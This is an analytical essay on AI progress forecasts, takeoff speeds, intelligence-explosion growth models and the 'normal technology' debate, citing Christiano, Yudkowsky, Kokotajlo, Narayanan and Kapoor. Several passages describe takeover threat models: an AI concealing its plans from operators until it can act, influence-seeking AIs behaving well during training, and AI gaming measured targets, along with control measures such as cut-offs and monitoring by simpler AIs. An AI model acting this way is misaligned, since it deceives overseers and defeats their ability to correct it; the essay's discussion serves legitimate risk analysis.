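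Whether AI progress has accelerated depends on the units used to measure it. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, whereas no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One more point on a test might represent a huge improvement or hardly any. Researchers can be fairly sure that one model is better than another, but much less sure by how much.

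### Contests and a wager

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, close to their forecast for 2025. Their forecast was also too low on a broad test of knowledge, where they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. It was too high on resistance to images altered to fool a classifier, where they expected 70% and the best system scored 67%.

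Early in 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly bet on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within its time limits. The bet was connected to their disagreement over whether AI will advance gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano put the probability of gold below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under their rules was usually the sixth.

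In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this sort of question. But Yudkowsky had only said that the probability was at least 16%, so he may still have thought that gold probably wouldn't happen.

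AI then progressed faster in research-level mathematics than nearly everyone had forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a long-running survey of forecasters. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something like it in July 2025, which Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

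### Scoring AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following years a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what happened.

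Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario early in 2026. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, such as AI agents that could order a meal but struggled to find users. The numerical ones missed in both directions:

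| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

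Lifland and Kokotajlo may have been lenient in grading their own predictions, but they published every verdict. They also averaged over categories of prediction, which gave a worse result than averaging over individual predictions would have. Other forecasters got the software test wrong too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88% on the test by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

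For most of 2026, AI progress looked slower than the *AI 2027* scenario had forecast, but by November it appeared to be ahead on one crucial measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. That month, METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if the estimate is right, AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

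These forecasters have moved their dates a long way in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They reached this view largely because of METR's study, whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is a lot of weight to put on a study that outsiders can't fully check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He adds that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move the predicted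 dates dramatically.

Other public forecasters have mixed records too. The annual *State of AI Report* has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* examines a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that freely available models would fade in importance, as clearly wrong.

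### Forecasts that came too early

AI progress has tended to outpace forecasts in the past two years, but several prominent earlier forecasts expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none.

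Driving and radiology demand more reliability than mathematics. A system that proved a famous theorem once in a hundred attempts would be extraordinary, provided someone could check the proofs, but a car that completed only half its journeys would be unusable. Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold therefore matters much more for some jobs than for others. Companies also have to win over regulators, insurers and customers before a capable system changes how people work.

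That helps explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. AI company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though only slightly by Todd's reckoning. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. Revenue, however, grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

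### What do the errors imply?

Recent forecasts were too slow, and many of them missed for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether a recent rise in the rate of progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and his forecasts for different tests all turned out too low. Because these misses share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many, which weakens the case for bringing every forecast forward. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that too few AI forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, including very fast ones.

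Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Suppose researchers need six years to develop a reliable way of monitoring AI, and the systems that require it are eight years away. If AI progress is 1.5 times as fast as expected, those systems arrive after five years and four months, before the monitoring is ready. If AI speeds up the monitoring research by the same factor, the research takes four years and still finishes first, but the margin shrinks from two years to 16 months. So a lot depends on whether safety research accelerates too. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to safety research, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible. Grey and Segerie list unpredictability among the factors that worsen every AI risk, because safety measures fall behind when capabilities arrive early.

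None of this shows that the outcome will be bad. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a p(doom) of 4% over that period. If the recent surprises raise the 40% to 80%, their p(doom) doubles to 8%, even though they think superintelligence is no more dangerous than before. If they also think the lost preparation time raises the 10% to 15%, their p(doom) reaches 12%. The increase to 80% follows from evidence about speed, but the increase to 15% requires an argument about what people would have done with the extra years.

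For the same reason, a good record of forecasting how fast AI will progress is only limited evidence that someone can forecast its dangers. Kokotajlo's forecasts of what AI companies would build are a reason to take his dates seriously, and the Olympiad result is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour. But no one has a record of correct forecasts about what goals a superintelligence would have.

Steinhardt's contest provides more relevant evidence because it covered both capability and a property that matters for safety. The forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and slightly overestimated how well AI would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. If that pattern held across many tests, it would be a reason to raise estimates of danger as well as speed, but the evidence on the safety side is one image benchmark from 2022, which is far too little to establish it.

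## Will the move to far more capable AI be gradual or sudden?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how fast an AI revolution would be. Hanson expected it to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Inventors would build on one another's work for decades or longer, as when gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own abilities would soon make it superintelligent. That might take a few hours or a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

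Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Robin Hanson, who argued for gradual change, thought the first AIs would be copies of human brains. That looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. But the case for gradual change doesn't depend on brain copying, and Paul Christiano has since become its best-known defender. If he is right, people will see the danger coming and can test AIs slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, in which case alignment methods will have to be ready before anyone can try them on the dangerous systems.

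### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave "gradual" a testable definition. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows nearly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

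Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual change is that people usually build and sell a weaker version of a valuable technology first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, half as much money would probably have been enough to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and someone would have built that one for the profits, leaving less for the next version to add.

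Christiano expects exceptions to gradual progress in areas where few people have been trying. In a September 2021 discussion, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed earlier programs at the board game Go. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thought this couldn't happen with the most advanced AI once companies had invested trillions of dollars in it, because they would already have found the easy improvements.

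History mostly supports Christiano, though some cases count against his view. Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, appears to be one, although the records are sparse. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten large jumps, but they chose trends likely to contain jumps, so this doesn't show how common jumps are. One was the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about six times higher than any man-made object had gone before. It achieved little militarily, which fits Christiano's view that jumps are easier on measures few people care about. Another came with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but the fastest crossing time fell abruptly as soon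 as one could fly far enough.

Christiano's test measures the economy rather than AI, so AI can improve smoothly and still fail it. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year and AI's output adds to theirs. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 112.5 to 225. The total rose by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate.

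### Can a small improvement have a sudden effect?

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions of a technology nearly always exist beforehand. For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. But he denies that an AI with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the design of a human brain but haven't travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

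He therefore thinks progress often looks smooth only on a measure chosen afterwards. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal about an improved test score, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone later works out the right measure and draws a steady curve through both years, but by then it is too late for the curve to be useful.

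A nuclear reactor has a real threshold. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with *N*₀ fissions, then after *n* generations the number is

$$N_n = N_0 k^n$$

Yudkowsky compares two nuclear chain reactions, one with a *k* (the average number of new fissions each fission causes) of 0.999 and the other with a *k* of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. He expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold, so a small design improvement could turn a system whose self-improvement dies out into one that rapidly becomes more capable.

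His other main example is human evolution. A fairly small genetic change turned an ape that could use simple tools into one that could eventually build nuclear plants, so he infers that a small change to an AI's design might bring a huge range of new abilities. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities were still available. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, are looking hard for anything that would make their products more useful.

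Yudkowsky replies that this explains why the human jump might not recur but doesn't show that it won't. That is fair, but one case in which nobody was looking for the gains is weak evidence about how often jumps occur when thousands of people are looking. Alexander concluded that the comparison shouldn't be given much weight.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the economy would give any warning. He says researchers can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He has suggested that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. AIs might also hide what they can do. An AI would have reason to wait while it could conceal only 95% of its plans from its operators, and might act once it could conceal all of them. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until everyone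 suddenly dies. If that is right, Christiano's four-year doubling never happens, and nobody can use his test to settle the argument in time.

### Confidence about the end but not the journey

Yudkowsky compares AI development to a rocket leaving the atmosphere. He told Christiano that his more confident statements are about what happens after "the turbulence subsides". He expects early AIs, and the reactions of companies and governments, to be strange in ways nobody can foresee. He thinks the result of building something far more capable than people is easier to predict, for the same reason that Stockfish's victory in a chess game is easier to predict than its moves.

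Christiano thought this demanded too little of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that systems such as AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 had surprised gradualists. Christiano replied that anyone who wants credit for that has to say beforehand what they expect. They tried to arrange a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that it would soon be worth somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double in value annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Such a wide forecast is honest, but neither result would give it much support. They eventually agreed on the bet about the Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky won.

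Christiano's guess about Codex implies a value of no more than about $320 million a year by 2026. Programming tools would have exceeded that even if they brought in only 1% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion in annualised revenue. This suggests he underestimated the speed of growth, though not necessarily its smoothness.

Christiano did better on investment. In 2021 he expected companies' spending on AI research, and probably their revenue from AI, to reach the trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI companies are now investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Revenue is still far below the trillions Christiano expected, but a few people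 with an obscure prototype look much less likely to build the first superintelligence than they did in 2021.

Yudkowsky's position is still coherent, since someone can know where a process ends without knowing its course. But if his theory allows almost any course, ordinary progress in AI can do little to confirm it. So he has to rely on an argument about what would cause the sudden change, and the cause he stresses most is AI that improves AI.

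### When AI does the research

Christiano expects feedback from automated research too, but thinks AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. In his view, AI will at some point make the whole field progress twice as fast. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might last a month or even an hour.

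So far it has lasted much longer than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures, along with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, seem to fit the intermediate stage that Christiano predicted, at least inside one company.

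The economy, however, is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and superintelligence follows quickly, there won't be time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano would then have been right that AI research speeds up gradually, but wrong to predict that doubling.

Whether the feedback keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from growth economics:

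$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how much harder new improvements become to find. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then

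$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant. The two cases are separated by the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. If *r* is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. At exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace.

Researchers have estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If *λ* were 0.8 and *β* were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

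A *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling them less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is reduced to 1 and *r* is unchanged, reaching the tenfold pace takes nearly two years. That is still very fast, but *r* may also be too high. For two of the three areas, the 90% range of estimates for *r* extends below 1. The historical data also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

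The equation also treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, or people become a bottleneck on whatever it can't do. It must also get more work out of each chip, because otherwise the same chips have to cover ever more tasks.

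Each condition has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the data are too poor for a precise probability. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. Faster growth in METR's time horizon, like the growth METR reported in November, would raise the estimate for the range of tasks but leave the one for efficiency near 1.

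### Chips, time and other brakes

Neither model includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A million automated researchers wouldn't help much if they were waiting for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, research labour could substitute for computing power quite easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. But a shortage could stop it if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the most advanced models. Researchers can already learn a lot from small experiments, though nobody knows how well those lessons will hold for much larger models.

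Each round of improvement also takes time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who double the speed of the chips they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

After four years, their speed would be infinite. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on the rounds becoming arbitrarily short. If every round has some minimum length, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, but it can never become infinitely fast. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, although developers can make some improvements without retraining it. Ord thinks progress might speed up as machines take over from people, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

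Researchers at METR (2026) list several more reasons why an acceleration might not last, including a shortage of data and the possibility that AI's skill at research won't carry over to other work. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better records may not settle the matter. Ord points out that, outside the simplest models, nobody can tell from a limited stretch of progress whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on returns at levels of capability AI hasn't reached.

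### Fast without a jump

Even gradual growth can be too fast for people to manage. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks, without any sudden jump. The growth would eventually slow, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that nobody knows when. They suggest that people may face a series of transformations rather than a single leap when AI reaches human level.

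MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the past century happening in ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think and argue at their usual speed and need as much sleep. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

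## Would gradual change prevent catastrophe?

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to improve continuously, but they still think it could end in disaster. They compare this to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point next to it, but nobody should try to ski down. Gradual improvement therefore isn't reassuring without a further argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-known one in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that even very fast progress in AI research would change the world slowly, over decades, and that people can stay in control during that change.

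### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods, such as language models, and "innovation" for the products that companies build with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws and ways of organising work. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does most of its good and harm once people use it, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change elsewhere.

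Those who expect AI to bring gradual change cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to detect beforehand. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two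 thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Practice in the real world is slow too. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because each round of driving and data collection could be only a little more ambitious than the last.

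### Power and intelligence

Slow adoption wouldn't help much if a superintelligence could simply take what it wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people get it mostly from tools and knowledge. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. AI should therefore be compared with people who are using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

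On this view, safety depends mainly on what people let an AI system do. Its operators can limit its access to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs and have simpler, more reliable AIs watch it. A badly misaligned system should also fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

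This is a good argument against an AI that is dangerous because it takes orders too literally, but a weaker one against an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop people interfering. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers already test for it and can examine a model's internal workings. They also admit that in chess a human partner adds almost nothing to a strong program. If AI became equally good at supervising other AIs, people might add little to that supervision.

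The AI Futures Project also rejects their doubts about the word "superintelligence". It cites a satirical paper that uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and a person standing on a train is bigger than the train. Some comparisons of intelligence have no clear answer, such as Mozart with Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

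### What would prove them wrong?

AI can be a normal technology and still have unpredictable effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's technical development is easier to foresee than its effects on society. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was very accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about the direction of social change. Chatbots that flattered their users into delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation hadn't arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if the technology stops improving.

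They are more definite about the overall pace. Asked by Kokotajlo's group what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They expect that AI will later be far more advanced and that people will spend much of their working time controlling it, but they don't forecast what comes after that. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted computers. Having no forecast for that later period limits how reassuring their view can be, because the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear might arrive then.

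Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, so an impressive new model wouldn't count against their view. But they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* also recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

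Narayanan and Kapoor give the clearest test of their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, published in Asterisk. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

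### Who has to adopt it?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, even though the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient today. In one study, 76% of doctors used it to help make clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

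Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having used AI is different from relying on it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are now old. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that Meta's system for AI agents, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users. However, user numbers are weak evidence of what people trust the agents to do.

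How quickly the average user adopts AI may not matter much to the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for regulators or retraining a workforce. By May 2026, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's approved code. If AI speeds up AI research, adoption by AI companies matters most, and it has already begun.

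Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because so much of it is secret. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, says the United States almost had a military confrontation with China over a ship because of an intelligence report that AI had made up. If her account is right, caution doesn't always keep unreliable AI out of dangerous settings.

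The AI Futures Project also doubts that the slow progress of self-driving cars shows a general limit on how fast AI can advance. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent training self-driving cars may only show how inefficiently AI used to learn.

An attacker can skip adoption altogether. Nageswaran (2026), in *Do humans know when to stop?*, relays a point by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch that AI becomes dangerous well before it is reliable enough to replace workers. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of its tasks, and that its successes are independent. An attacker who needs one success in five attempts has a

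$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

chance of getting it. An employer who needs five tasks in a row to go right has only a 3% chance. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many things have to go right before AI transforms the economy. That is a good reason to expect its benefits slowly, but much less of a reason to expect its harms slowly.

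In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and on society becoming better able to absorb harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, agrees with them about jobs and the economy but not about safety. These views are consistent, because slow economic change doesn't show that defenders will have the advantage. According to Matias and Zhang, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a month later that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

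### Losing control slowly

Paul Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, but he gave an early account of how one could go wrong. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the trouble begins when people train AI on results they can measure. A police force can improve its crime figures by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. A company can raise its profits by serving its customers or by manipulating them. As AI gets better at producing the measured result, the easier but worse methods become more effective.

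People notice some abuses and pass new rules. But they have to measure whether the rules are working, often with AI's help, and AI then learns to satisfy the new measure. Human judgement gradually counts for less. Figures for wealth and safety may keep improving throughout, so people may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a more sudden collapse. Some AIs may learn to seek influence, and behaving well during training would be a good way to get it. Once society depends on these systems, a war or natural disaster could cause some of them to fail, and the failures could spread to others faster than people could recover. The collapse would be quick, but the dependence that made it possible would have built up over years.

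*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a route to losing control in which no AI has to seek power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives the public some hold over them besides the vote. That hold could weaken in stages:

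1. AI does more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and firms that refuse to use it lose business to firms that do.
2. Wages become a smaller part of total income. Ordinary people do less of the spending, so the economy produces less for them.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and use AI in place of officials and police. They have less need of the public's cooperation.
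4. AI produces more of the news, art and companionship that shape what people believe and want.
5. These changes reinforce one another. For instance, rich companies lobby for laws that allow more automation, and a government that resists them falls behind its rivals.

Each decision could make sense for whoever made it, but people might eventually be unable to change course. They could even die out if the economy stopped providing what they need.

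Oil states are a rough precedent for the third stage. Many governments that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are unaccountable to their people. Norway's is accountable, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. So good institutions may survive the loss of the public's bargaining power, at least while the public keeps some of its other powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor take several of these dangers seriously. They say that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy deserve more attention than a takeover by AI. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so firms and governments would still need people and the process would stop partway.

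They also expect firms to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. This incentive should work for mistakes customers can see. But Christiano worries about AI that is very good at producing results that look right, and a firm could lose money by correcting such results.

### When do small failures teach?

Much of the hope in gradual change is that people will make small mistakes before they can make a fatal one. This requires a warning, a cause that the warning shares with the later catastrophe, and a repair before it is too late:

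$$P(\text{lesson prevents it}) = P(\text{warning}) \times P(\text{same cause} \mid \text{warning}) \times P(\text{repair} \mid \text{same cause, warning})$$

With illustrative values of 90%, 70% and 60%, the chance is about 38%. Gradual change mainly raises the chance of a warning. It may also leave more time for a repair, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will make one.

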